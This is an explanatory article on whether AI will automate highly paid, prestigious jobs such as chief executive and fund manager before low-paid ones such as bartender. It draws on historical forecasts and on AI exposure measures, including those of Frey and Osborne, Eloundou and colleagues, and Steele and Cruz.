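# Which jobs automation replaces first: whether pay and prestige protect work in management, investment, bartending and other occupations

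## What does it mean to say that high-status jobs are automated first?

The inversion argument is the claim that software will take over high-status, well-paid jobs before low-status, low-paid ones, because people at the top of a firm work mainly on documents and figures, while a bartender has to pour, carry, clean and deal with whoever walks in. People discussing automation's effects on employment usually assume the opposite order, with machines taking low-paid, low-status jobs first and reaching the top of an organisation last, if at all.

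The argument centres on upper management and capital allocation. Upper management, often called the C-suite, consists of the chief executives and other senior officers who set a firm's direction. (Middle managers pass on decisions from above and supervise the people who do the work.) Capital allocation means deciding which firms, projects or assets receive money. The idea that high-status jobs are automated first is older than today's AI, since the economist Herbert Simon published a similar forecast in 1960, but systems that read and write fluent text have renewed interest in it.

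### Tasks, occupations and exposure

Economists who study automation separate a task, which is one piece of work, from an occupation, which is the bundle of tasks that goes with one job title. Most measures of AI's reach rest on O*NET, a US government database. Its current version covers 923 occupations and 18,796 pairings of an occupation with a task, by the count of Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*

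Bundling matters because employers cannot always separate the tasks in a job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give the example of travel receipts. Most professionals file their own expense claims, and no separate profession has developed to do it, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. An employer may therefore still need the person even when a machine does one of the tasks well.

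Exposure is the estimated share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or greatly speed up. Mouchel and colleagues count a task as exposed if a current AI system could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose system can achieve this alone, ½ if it would also need extra software, access to company data or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes. Someone who spends half the week on tasks that score 1, a fifth on tasks that score ½ and the rest on tasks that score 0 has an exposure of 0.6. Mouchel and colleagues state that exposure is not a measure of displacement or adoption, or a wage forecast, so this score does not mean that 60 percent of the job is about to disappear. They also treat the ½ as a convention that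 no data can settle.

Automation in the strict sense means that a machine does a task, while augmentation means that a person stays in charge and uses the machine to work faster or better. The same software can do either. A finance director may use it to draft a budget, or the board may get the budget directly from the software. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, studied records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and found that higher-paying jobs lean slightly towards augmentation. Displacement is a fall in the number of people in an occupation because machines do its work.

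### Pay and prestige

"High-status" can refer to pay or prestige, which researchers measure separately. Pay is the simpler of the two. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Top Executives* page puts the median annual wage of chief executives at $213,990 in May 2025, against $50,980 for all occupations. For bartenders, O*NET's *National Wages 35-3011.00* gives a median of $34,340. The executive figure excludes the stock options and bonuses that make the heads of large corporations rich, and it includes many people who run small organizations. The lowest-paid tenth of chief executives earned less than $75,700, while the highest-paid tenth of bartenders earned at least $73,770.

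Occupational prestige is the social standing of an occupation as the public rates it. The standard American ratings come from the 2012 General Social Survey. *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey* (Smith and Son, 2014) describes the method. Interviewers gave each respondent 90 cards, each with a job title on it, to sort into a ladder of nine boxes by social standing. About a thousand people rated 860 titles between them. Bartenders averaged 3.6 out of 9 and bankers 6.1. The survey did not include "chief executive", but the closest title, a board member of a large corporation, averaged 6.9. Most titles went to only one of twelve subgroups, so fewer than a hundred people rated the board member, and small differences between such ratings mean little.

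Hout and Smith found that credentials and pay both predict these ratings, and that income counted for more in 2012 than in 1989. But pay and prestige match only loosely. Elevator repairers had a median wage of $106,580 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, yet the public rated them 4.3, about the same as bricklayers. The public rated ministers and priests 6.3, close to lawyers, but clergy earned an average of $54,868 in 2024, about $15,000 below the national average, according to Data USA's *Clergy* page. Christ, Fleming and colleagues also note that firefighters, academics and schoolteachers can have higher standing than their income would suggest.

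These mismatches are useful for testing the inversion argument. The argument implies that software should have trouble replacing both elevator repairers, because they work in shafts, and priests, because they work with people. The content of the work would then decide which jobs are automated first, and pay and prestige would be only rough signs of that content.

### Four things that "replaced" can mean

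A statement that AI has replaced some group of workers may refer to any of four events:

- AI becomes able to do the tasks.
- Firms adopt it for those tasks.
- Employment in the occupation falls.
- Pay in the occupation falls.

One of these does not always lead to the next. Capability can sit unused for years where access is poor, integration costs too much or nobody wants the output. Adoption may eliminate many jobs or none, depending on how easily the software can replace workers and how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper.

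Steele and Cruz illustrate the part about substitution with an office that makes reports from software (A) and analysts' time (H), where output is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and ρ sets how readily one input replaces the other. Ten units of each give ten reports. Now let the software become twice as efficient. With ρ = −1, where software and analysts mostly need each other, output rises to 13.3 reports. With ρ = 0.8, where software substitutes easily, it rises to 14.8. The gap looks modest until one asks what happens if customers want only ten reports. The same formula then requires about 6.7 units of analysts' time in the first case and only about 1.8 in the second. If cheaper reports attract enough new orders, on the other hand, the office may keep all its analysts or hire more.

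Employment and pay can also move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson compare two clerical occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. The number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

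Autor and Thompson attribute the contrast to the kind of work that remained after computerization. In accounting, software automated routine bookkeeping and left problem-solving that fewer people could do, so pay rose and the occupation shrank. In stockrooms, it automated the more skilled tasks, such as checking and pricing, and left counting and shelving, so many more workers entered the occupation at lower wages. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting employment may instead have fallen because clerks were productive enough for fewer of them to meet demand. Thompson told MIT Sloan that employers can often manage a shrinking, better-paid role by not replacing people who leave, but that falling pay is harder to handle because it hurts morale.

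The inversion argument therefore needs to specify what happens first, such as AI becoming able to do the work or workers losing jobs or income. AI might become capable of most of a chief executive's job while the executive keeps both the post and the salary. A bartender might lose income even if bartending isn't automated, because office workers who had lost their jobs could compete for shifts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bartenders* page lists no formal credential and only short on-the-job training, so the occupation is open to them.

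### The argument, step by step

Set out as premises, the inversion argument runs as follows:

1. Senior work takes in text and numbers and puts out text and numbers.
2. Software handles text and numbers well.
3. Physical and face-to-face work resists automation.
4. The higher the pay, the more an employer saves by replacing the person.
5. Therefore senior work goes first.

The third premise draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, are harder for machines than much abstract reasoning. The argument needs this premise because its conclusion is about which jobs are automated first. Under comparative advantage, work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, even if one party is absolutely better at everything. For managers to be replaced before bartenders, machines must therefore be good at board papers and relatively worse at running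 a bar.

The first premise is the easiest to attack. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists directing budgets and analysing financial statements and sales reports among top executives' duties, and these fit the premise well. But it also lists negotiating contracts, consulting staff and board members, and appointing department heads. Much of that work is done face to face, and under the third premise, face-to-face work will resist automation. The argument therefore applies to executives only to the extent that they work from documents.

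The argument also has a gap between its premises and its conclusion. The first three premises concern what machines can do, and the fourth gives an employer a motive, but someone still has to decide to automate. At the top of a firm, the people with the authority to decide are often the people who would be replaced.

Supporters make claims of different strengths. The most cautious is that better-paid jobs are more exposed to automation on average. In support of this, Steele and Cruz found that exposure rises with salary in the models published since 2020, though jobs in healthcare practice tend to combine good pay with low exposure. A stronger claim is that managers are replaced before the people they manage. An average across hundreds of occupations cannot establish this, because the claim is about the order of replacement within a firm. The strongest claim is that executives and investors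 are replaced first and bartenders last.

One can accept the cautious version and reject the others. *What happens when the 'good' jobs are automated away?*, an undated blog essay, predicts that machines will take over a lot of well-paid, high-status work by the end of the decade. But it also predicts that firms will first freeze hiring, then shed older staff and people early in their careers, and cut senior positions last.

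### Two statements from February 2026

In *A modest proposal for the use of AI*, published on the academic blog Crooked Timber on 4 February 2026, the philosopher Lisa Herzog suggested replacing the C-suite but keeping team leaders who work alongside their colleagues. Herzog (2026) argued that top managers base their decisions on aggregated data and on papers in which other people have already laid out the options. By the time a question reaches the top, physical experience, a sense of place and personal ties to the workforce no longer play a part, so it hardly matters that AI lacks them. She added that, given what top managers earn, replacing them would save more money than replacing "people doing the actual work".

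The title borrows from Jonathan Swift's satire, and Herzog wrote in the post that none of this was going to happen. In the comments she called it "half serious only". Her serious point was that managers are dangerously far from the shop floor, and that "running things" may not be a skill you can separate from knowing the things being run. She wrote that anyone who believes it can be separated has to wonder why it should take a human.

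Her readers found two weaknesses in her argument. One calculated that Apple's twelve top managers would each have to cost at least $150 million a year to match the pay of its workforce, even if every worker earned the minimum wage. Replacing top managers can therefore save a lot per person but little overall. Another pointed out that somebody would choose the AI, adjust it and decide what data it received. Those people would be the real executives, and they could use the AI to avoid blame. The second objection is more damaging because it suggests that automating a firm's top jobs may only shift control to people who are less visible.

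The same week, Leif Weatherby, director of the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, reached a similar position from the history of mathematics in *Automate the C-Suite*, published in The Ideas Letter. He argues that modern AI grew out of optimisation, the search for the best value of a stated objective, and so did the economic theory large firms use to justify their decisions. If an executive's task is to maximise one quantity given the data, it is the same kind of task as the spreadsheet work done lower in the firm, and no natural barrier stops automation from moving up the organisation chart. He concludes that machines have logically removed the need for executives and boards.

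The word "logically" limits the claim, since Weatherby says that he is not making a policy proposal and does not think CEOs will be abolished. He sees firms adopting AI in a way that tightens control over middle management but stops short of the C-suite. At most, he imagines that shareholders might one day leave the chief executive's post empty and rely instead on a figure like the commissioner of the National Football League, who is more politician than manager. He also quotes a remark by the computer scientist Ben Recht that is in tension with his thesis: "you can't optimize a trade-off". When a firm has to weigh profit against safety, or this year against the next ten, someone must first decide what counts as better, which is roughly what executives say their job is.

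### The case for the usual order

On the opposing view, the same high salaries are a sign that these jobs will be automated last. Employers pay more for what is scarce, and at the top of an organisation that means judgement in situations without precedent, the trust of staff and investors, and a person willing to answer for the result. The argument is that machines will supply these last, and that as analysis becomes cheaper, people who know what to do with it will become more valuable.

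Economic research supports this. In Autor and Thompson's model, expertise earns a premium because beginners cannot do an expert's tasks, although experts can do beginners' tasks. Their measure of how much expertise an occupation's tasks require predicts how well the occupation pays. Historical data also support it. Axios' *Automation puts a premium on decision-making jobs* (2021) reported on work by David Deming of the Harvard Kennedy School, who found that as computers spread, the share of US jobs requiring decision-making rose from 6 percent in 1960 to 34 percent in 2018. Over the same period, the share of wages going to management and related occupations more than doubled, to 32 percent.

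That record is an uncertain guide to the future. In those decades, machines took over routine work while people still made the decisions, and Deming's figures end before software could draft a strategy or write the case for an acquisition. In Autor and Thompson's model, expertise earns higher pay only while people have to supply it. Once a machine performs an occupation's expert tasks, less expert workers can enter and pay tends to fall.

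A high salary also does not always reflect scarcity. Part of it may be what economists call rent, which is pay above what would be needed to keep the worker in the job. A salary inflated by rent is little guide to how hard the work is to automate, and it gives the employer an extra reason to try automating it.

The argument from responsibility is harder to dismiss, since it does not depend on who makes better decisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that top executives are often held responsible for their organisation's success, and a board that is unhappy with the results can fire a person, who will care about losing the job. But this protects the executive's position more than the work that goes with it. Weatherby describes a human who merely signs for what the machine has produced. A firm might well keep such a person as chief executive for a long time, at a salary that would depend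 on how many other people investors would trust to sign.

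## How did earlier forecasts about managers and manual workers fare?

Forecasts that computers would take over managers' work began in the late 1950s, when few companies owned a computer. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in *Management in the 1980's*, published in the Harvard Business Review, that computers would reduce the number of middle managers. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) sets out the reasoning that Leavitt, Whisler and later writers shared. On this view, middle managers mostly passed information up and instructions down, so once a computer did this, top managers could bypass them and make more of the decisions themselves. Most of the remaining middle managers' jobs would become routine, a few middle managers would rise into the top group, and the organisation would become shaped like an hourglass.

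In this forecast, executives gain from the computer and people in the middle of the firm lose, so the forecast fits neither the usual assumption nor the inversion argument.

In 1966 Leavitt returned to the question with David Klahr in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*. They reported that computers had taken over many routine jobs at lower levels, but that top managers' jobs had hardly changed and middle managers "have not been swept away". They attributed this to the way work moves through a firm. A new problem, such as whether to expand a plant, usually arrives at the top in a vague form. Senior people define it and pass it down, and the levels below turn it into a procedure. Payroll was already a procedure, so a computer could take it over at once.

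Klahr and Leavitt did not expect executives to stay protected for good. They thought that heuristic programs, which narrow a problem down by making good but fallible guesses, might do to upper management what simpler programs had done to clerks. They also saw that firms differ in how much of their work is information. An insurance company handles very few physical objects, so a computer program could in principle replace most of its structure, while a carmaker still has to build cars.

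Later evidence on middle managers was contradictory. Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite a 1988 estimate that information technology had eliminated almost a third of American middle-management jobs, about two million. Interviews at 19 insurance companies also pointed to fewer layers of management. But at a shoe manufacturer, new computer systems cut clerical staff by 17 percent and increased managerial staff by more than 22 percent. Pinsonneault and Kraemer argue that the result depends on who controls the computers and the firm's other decisions. When top managers control both, they tend to use the technology to remove middle managers, but when control is spread out, middle managers use it to add to their own numbers.

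The forecasters were more accurate about what managers' work would involve. Leavitt (1963), in *The Manager Of Tomorrow*, told training directors that line managers would have to become "eggheads" who analysed data rather than relying on experience as their predecessors had. They would make bigger decisions, find out sooner whether those decisions had worked, and go out of date faster as knowledge grew. This forecast of augmentation describes the spread of spreadsheets and business degrees fairly well. *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, a later commentary in *Management Science*, concluded that it would be, to the extent that automation meant systems planning, the latest machines and mathematics beyond simple arithmetic, a definition that already covers a manager with a good computer.

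### Simon's division of labour

In his 1960 essay, *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, Herbert Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation (as reported in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). But he added that this did not show how firms would use them. A RAND Corporation paper, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), similarly argued that once programmers have solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer depends less on feasibility than on economic and other consequences.

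Simon's economic argument rested on comparative advantage. He concluded that if computers were 100 times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, with equal quality in both, the computers would make the investments and the executives would handle the grievances.

For example, suppose an executive can make one investment decision or settle one grievance in an hour, while a computer can make 100 decisions or settle ten grievances. A firm has ten executives and one computer. If the executives invest and the computer handles grievances, the firm makes ten investment decisions and settles ten grievances an hour. If they swap, it still settles ten grievances but makes 100 investment decisions. The computer is better at both tasks, but the executives keep their jobs because the computer's time is more valuable when spent on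 investment decisions.

In this example, the machine takes over capital allocation, the prestigious part of the job, and leaves the executives with work that a personnel officer might do. Simon had therefore arrived at the same order as the inversion argument for tasks, with prestigious work automated first, but not for occupations, because the executives keep their jobs.

However, the example reveals little about executives' pay. One computer-hour settles as many grievances as ten executive-hours, so the firm has no reason to pay an executive more per hour than a tenth of the price of an hour of computing. That could have been a good salary when computers were rare and expensive, but computing became far cheaper. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, cites William Nordhaus's estimate that the real cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least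 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, mostly since 1980. If computers had been able to handle grievances at Simon's ratio, executives could not have earned a living doing so. For most of that period computers could not handle grievances at all, which protected executives better than comparative advantage would have.

In a similar example, Simon argued that if computers were 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms would employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. The number of bookkeeping clerks did fall, but stenographers nearly disappeared from offices too, partly because cheap software let managers type their own letters. Simon had compared stenographers only with computers and had not considered that managers might do the work.

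Simon expected computers to match human problem-solving within a decade, but wrote that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". Hands and legs mattered because they could bring a flexible worker to wherever the work was, even over rough ground. He was right about the order, but his date was far too early. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his essay as remarkably prescient compared with most other predictions, though a little too optimistic about what computers would soon do. According to Langlois, Simon maintained in a 1994 interview that his only failed prediction was about a computer beating the world chess champion, and that he had missed the date by only a factor of four.

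### Who remains, on Langlois's reading

Langlois drew from Simon's essay a list of the people who would still have jobs in an automated economy. It includes workers who do small tasks that nobody finds worth automating and workers who maintain the machines. Bosses would remain as a kind of maintenance worker, handling whatever falls outside the routine, though Simon expected less need for them as supervisors. Designers would also remain, including top managers, who design the organisation itself. Personal-service workers are on the list because they deal with other people, the least predictable environment. Langlois read Simon as saying that work would shift over time towards design, management and personal service, so both executives and bartenders would still have jobs.

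Langlois argues that a machine can handle variety when someone has listed the possibilities in advance, as when a customer picks a processor and a hard drive from Dell's menu, but fails when something unlisted arrives. Firms therefore put people between an unpredictable world and a production system that needs regular inputs, and he counts top managers among these human buffers.

He also quotes Shoshana Zuboff's history of office work, which explains how senior jobs survived earlier rounds of rationalisation. Whenever firms could reduce part of an executive's work to a system, they moved that part to a new, lower-level job. Middle management and clerical work both grew out of this process, and executives kept the work that nobody could write down.

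Firms can also change the surroundings to suit the machine. Langlois illustrates this point, which is Simon's, with railways. One can flatten the terrain and lay tracks instead of building something that adapts to rough ground. A manual job may therefore disappear even though no robot can do it the way a person does. This approach has limits where customers are involved. Cash machines took over much of the bank teller's routine work, but the automat, a restaurant that served food from coin-operated compartments, failed to displace waiters.

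Langlois argued that it would still make economic sense to build machines that do a narrow set of things well, for the same reasons that workers specialise. That premise has held up poorly. A single language model can now draft a contract, analyse a balance sheet and answer a complaint, without the firm having to list the possible complaints first. This weakens his case for managers and designers much more than his case for people who work with their hands.

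### Moravec's paradox and Pinker's six jobs

Simon's remark about eyes, hands and legs anticipated Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He attributed this difference to evolution. Natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning evolved more recently, and people find it difficult because they are not very good at it, so a machine needs less skill to match them.

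Langlois gives the example of taking an egg out of a refrigerator. A person does this without thinking, but a robot has to find the egg among other objects, plan a path for its arm, and grip the shell firmly enough to lift it without breaking it.

In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker predicted that a new generation of intelligent machines would put stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members in danger of being replaced. He expected gardeners, receptionists and cooks to be "secure in their jobs for decades to come".

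More than three decades later, the three jobs that Pinker thought were in danger still exist. Financial analysts became more numerous, because databases and spreadsheets let each of them cover more companies and investors wanted the extra analysis. Demand for petrochemical engineers has followed conditions in the oil and chemical industries more closely than progress in software. Many parole boards now consult statistical risk scores, but the law gives the decision to the board, and where boards lost their power to release prisoners, legislators took it away.

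Pinker was right about gardeners and cooks. Robot mowers cut some lawns and machines do some kitchen work, but people still do most of both jobs. He was only partly right about receptionists. The occupation survives, but phone menus, websites and online booking now handle many of the enquiries receptionists used to answer, without needing to hold an open-ended conversation. If nine in ten callers want an appointment or the opening hours, a firm can use cheap software for those calls and keep one person to answer the rest.

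Pinker mistakenly assumed that workers would lose their jobs in order of how easily machines could do their tasks. His forecast for the professionals was wrong for thirty years, but it may still come true now that software can do much more of their work.

### Why middle-wage jobs shrank first

During those decades, jobs in the middle of the pay range shrank most. According to the MIT notes, job growth since the end of the 1960s forms a U shape when broad groups of occupations are ranked by average pay. Managers and professionals at the top increased rapidly, and janitors, security guards and food-service workers at the bottom also increased, while blue-collar and clerical jobs in the lower middle declined. Economists call this polarisation, or the hollowing-out of middle-wage work.

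The standard explanation comes from a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who sorted work by whether it is routine. They call a task routine if it follows an exhaustive set of rules, whether or not it is dull or simple. The rules matter because, as Autor explains, a programmer must understand every step before writing the program, and the computer then carries out those steps exactly. Payroll, alphabetical filing and repetitive assembly are all routine in this sense, and many of the people who did such work earned middling wages.

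Programmers could not automate other work because nobody could state the rules for doing it. Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Autor's examples are developing a hypothesis, which is a scientist's work, and organising a closet, which is a housekeeper's.

A simple model shows why this was so good for the people at the top. Let S be the labour that computers can replace, C the amount of computing a firm uses, and N the labour that computers cannot replace. Output is

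Q = (S + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where β lies between 0 and 1. Inside the bracket, computing and replaceable labour simply add up, so one can stand in for the other, and the falling price of computing drags down the pay of anyone who competes with it. N is outside the bracket and gains from everything inside it. If β is ½ and N stays the same, quadrupling the total in the bracket doubles output, and it also doubles the value of an extra hour of N. Managers and professionals were in that position, since cheap calculation made their judgement more productive. The original model predicts little effect in either direction on manual work that follows no routine, and indeed a faster spreadsheet does not do much for a cleaner.

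Autor quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who warned in 1965 that new technology threatened the office worker's skills of sorting, filing, checking and calculating. He identified the right tasks, but he also predicted that human labour itself would gradually become redundant, which did not happen. Autor also cautions against attributing all of polarisation to computers, because trade, offshoring, weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage affected the same jobs at the same time.

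This record provides half a century of evidence that computers benefit well-paid workers. The lowest-paid jobs also grew, so it does not support the common belief that they are the first to go.

### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

By 2013 computers had begun to learn from data, and in *The Future of Employment* (2013) the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne asked which jobs this would affect. They kept the formula above but moved many more tasks into the bracket. They argued that, given enough data, machines could already do almost any task that did not run into one of three engineering bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

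To turn this into numbers, they first held a workshop with machine-learning researchers and labelled 70 occupations by hand. A job got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming that large amounts of data were available, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the jobs they felt most confident about. They then described every occupation by nine O*NET variables:

- for perception and manipulation, finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job involves cramped spaces;
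- for creative intelligence, originality and knowledge of the fine arts;
- for social intelligence, social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Frey and Osborne trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled jobs to predict a job's label, 1 or 0, from these nine scores. The classifier combined an occupation's scores into a number f and converted it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so an f of 0 gives 0.5 and an f of 2 gives about 0.88. Frey and Osborne then applied the classifier to all 702 occupations for which they had data. They put 47 percent of American employment in the high-risk group, with a probability above 0.7, and said these jobs might be automatable within "perhaps a decade or two".

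Frey and Osborne estimated the probability of automation at 1.5 percent for chief executives and 77 percent for bartenders. These estimates are typical of their results, in which risk falls steeply as wages and education rise. If they are right, low-paid jobs will generally be automated before high-paid ones, the reverse of the order in the inversion argument.

The numbers are less reliable than they look. Frey and Osborne tested the classifier a hundred times by training it on half of the labelled jobs and checking it against the other half. Given one job labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about nine times in ten. This shows that it had learned to reproduce the researchers' judgements, but not that those judgements were right about the future. Frey and Osborne also did not forecast how many people would lose their jobs, since they left out wages, new demand and new occupations.

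The variables also make ordinary handiwork look easier to automate than it is, which matters for bartenders. O*NET's scale for manual dexterity reflects how difficult people find a task. Screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level, packing oranges quickly is a medium one and open-heart surgery is a high one. But by Moravec's paradox, packing oranges may be very hard for a robot. Frey and Osborne knew the problem well, and described robots that could not cope with small variations in a task repeated thousands of times a day, or recover after dropping an object. Even so, a job that needed only ordinary dexterity got a modest score for it, and if the job also needed little originality or negotiation, it had little else to lower its estimated risk of automation.

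Frey and Osborne expected two waves of automation with a plateau between them. The first would replace transport, office support and factory production jobs, along with many service jobs. Work that depends on creative and social intelligence would follow once engineers had overcome the bottlenecks to automating it. Their forecast covers "a decade or two", which runs until 2033, so it is too early to judge it fully, but their ordering of the bottlenecks has already proved wrong. They wrote that machines struggled with social interaction even when it was reduced to plain text, citing chat programs that could not persuade judges they were human. Language models have since mastered fluent conversation in text, while robots still have trouble with cluttered rooms and unfamiliar objects. Frey and Osborne did expect algorithms to improve on human programmers eventually, and they recognized that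 automated decisions already had a role in finance.

### From written rules to learned ones

The old pattern arose because a person had to write down the rules for the machine. Machine learning removes that limitation. In 2014, Autor described it as a way around Polanyi's paradox, because the machine infers from human examples the rules that people apply but cannot state. He still thought that tasks requiring flexibility, judgement and common sense posed immense challenges, which was a fair description at the time.

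A system that learns from examples depends much less on whether anyone can explain a task than on whether people have left a record of doing it. Large firms keep years of budgets, contracts, market analyses and board papers, and much of the world's professional writing is on the internet, but hardly anybody has recorded how hard a bartender grips a wet glass. In the formula, learning moves a good part of professional and managerial work from N into the bracket, where it has to compete with computing on price. Accordingly, measures of exposure published since 2020 tend to rise with pay, whereas Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation fell as pay rose.

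Executives' decisions may be harder to automate than their documents. The problems that reach the top of a firm are new and seldom resemble one another, as Klahr and Leavitt pointed out, so there are few past cases to learn from. Leavitt also observed in 1963 that managers often never find out whether a decision was a good one, because so much else happens between the decision and its effects. A model trained on thousands of proposals for new factories can learn to write a persuasive one without learning which factories made money.

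## Are better-paid jobs more exposed to AI?

In most measures published since 2020, better-paid jobs are on average more exposed to AI. But the relationship is loose, and the most exposed occupations are in the middle of the pay range. For example, chief executives are more exposed than bartenders but less exposed than their secretaries.

### How an occupation gets its score

Many researchers use scores that Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors published in 2024. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, list them for 923 O*NET occupations. Human raters and GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, rated each task 0, ½ or 1 on much the same scale that Mouchel and colleagues use, where ½ means that the language model would need extra software. But Mouchel and colleagues weight each task by working time, whereas Frank and colleagues count all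 tasks equally:

exposure = (sum of the task scores) ÷ (number of tasks)

O*NET lists 31 tasks for chief executives, and their exposure is 0.452, or 14 points out of a possible 31. Bartenders have 20 tasks and an exposure of 0.200, or 4 points out of 20. The average doesn't show how the points are spread, since four bartending tasks rated 1 would give the same result as eight rated ½. The scale is also coarse, especially for jobs with few tasks. Raising one task from 0 to 1 adds about 0.03 to the executives' score and 0.05 to the bartenders', but 0.14 to that of insurance underwriters, who have only seven tasks.

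By this measure, a chief executive's work is more than twice as exposed as a bartender's, which fits the inversion argument. Exposure also rises with rank in a restaurant, from dishwashers at 0 and cooks at 0.125 to the manager at 0.429. But in a head office, the chief executive is less exposed than much of the clerical staff, including executive secretaries at 0.636 and payroll clerks at 0.841. Whether the boss is more exposed than the workers depends on whether the workers also have desk jobs. Pay itself does not affect the score, and investment fund managers and hotel desk clerks both score 0.500.

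### Why the measures disagree

Steele and Cruz compared six existing measures and added one of their own. The oldest is Frey and Osborne's, which is based on hand-labelled jobs and engineering bottlenecks. In 2018 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate work activities against 23 criteria for machine learning, such as whether data are available. Michael Webb (2020) measured how far the verbs and nouns in AI patents overlap with those in task descriptions. Edward Felten and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,000 people about ten kinds of AI application, such as translation and image recognition. The respondents judged which of 52 human abilities each application could be used for, and the researchers weighted the abilities by their importance in each job.

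The table gives the six measures that Steele and Cruz plotted against salary. They left out a measure by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic because it uses much the same data as their own measure and the two correlate at 0.89.

| Measure | Main ingredient | As salary rises, exposure | Two most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Hand-labelled jobs and nine job traits | falls steeply | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter |
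| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ratings of suitability for machine learning | stays flat | Mechanical drafter, mortician |
| Webb | AI patents | rises | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician |
| Felten and colleagues | Ratings of human abilities | rises most steeply | Genetic counselor, financial examiner |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Ratings of what language models can do | rises | Telephone operator, telemarketer |
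| Steele and Cruz | Records of Claude and ChatGPT use | rises | Data warehousing specialist, business intelligence analyst |

The measures agree little about particular jobs, as the last column shows. Wastewater treatment operators are at the top of Webb's list, yet they score only 0.125 on the Eloundou scale, the same as restaurant cooks. Morticians, who come second for Brynjolfsson and colleagues, score 0.159 on that scale. Steele and Cruz found almost no correspondence among the three oldest measures, or between them and the later ones. The measures by Felten and Eloundou agree fairly well, although Felten's uses survey answers about abilities and Eloundou's uses ratings of tasks.

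Much of the disagreement comes from what each measure counts as AI. Webb's measure uses patents, which companies file more readily for hardware than for ways of using a chatbot, so it gives high scores to engineering and physical work. Felten's gives high scores to verbal and explanatory abilities, which puts lawyers and teachers near the top. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compares five measures and likewise finds that those by Frey and Osborne, Brynjolfsson and Webb rate engineering skills or low-skill manual work as most exposed. The change in the slope since 2013 therefore reflects a change of subject as well as better evidence, because Frey and Osborne studied computer-controlled equipment in general, while the recent measures mainly cover language models.

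Executives' scores depend especially on how a measure treats high-stakes tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treated these tasks as less suitable for machines, which lowers the scores of senior jobs and may explain why their measure does not rise with pay. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) uses an index by Gao and Huang in which stakes count for even more. Four language models rate how capable AI is of each work activity, from 0 to 3, and a separate score measures the business risk from 1 to 5. If the risk is high enough, the activity counts as impossible to automate, however capable AI is. Under such a rule, a decision to close a factory could score 0 even if AI made it better than the board.

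The Eloundou and Felten measures do not account for how much is at stake in the work. That makes them better measures of what AI can do, because the stakes affect whether firms are willing to use AI for a task, not whether AI can do it. But anyone who uses them as a forecast assumes that firms will hand over high-stakes work, such as a merger, as readily as low-stakes work, such as a newsletter.

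Steele and Cruz dealt with the disagreement by averaging the five most recent measures in the table, after rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On this average, exposure still rises modestly with salary, but the best-paid occupations, mostly doctors and chief executives, are near the median. A job can have a middling average because every measure puts it in the middle or because the measures contradict each other. For example, an occupation that is one standard deviation above the mean on two measures and two-thirds of one below it on the other three averages 0. On the Eloundou scores alone, chief executives are somewhat above the middle, since the median occupation scores 0.333 and the upper quarter begins at 0.500.

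### Exposure peaks below the top

Frank and colleagues matched the Eloundou scores to average wages in 767 occupations, which together employ 130.6 million Americans. Better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed. The correlation between exposure and the logarithm of the wage is 0.417, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in pay therefore account statistically for about a sixth of the variation in exposure (0.417 squared is 0.17). Weighting each occupation by its number of workers raises the correlation to 0.485.

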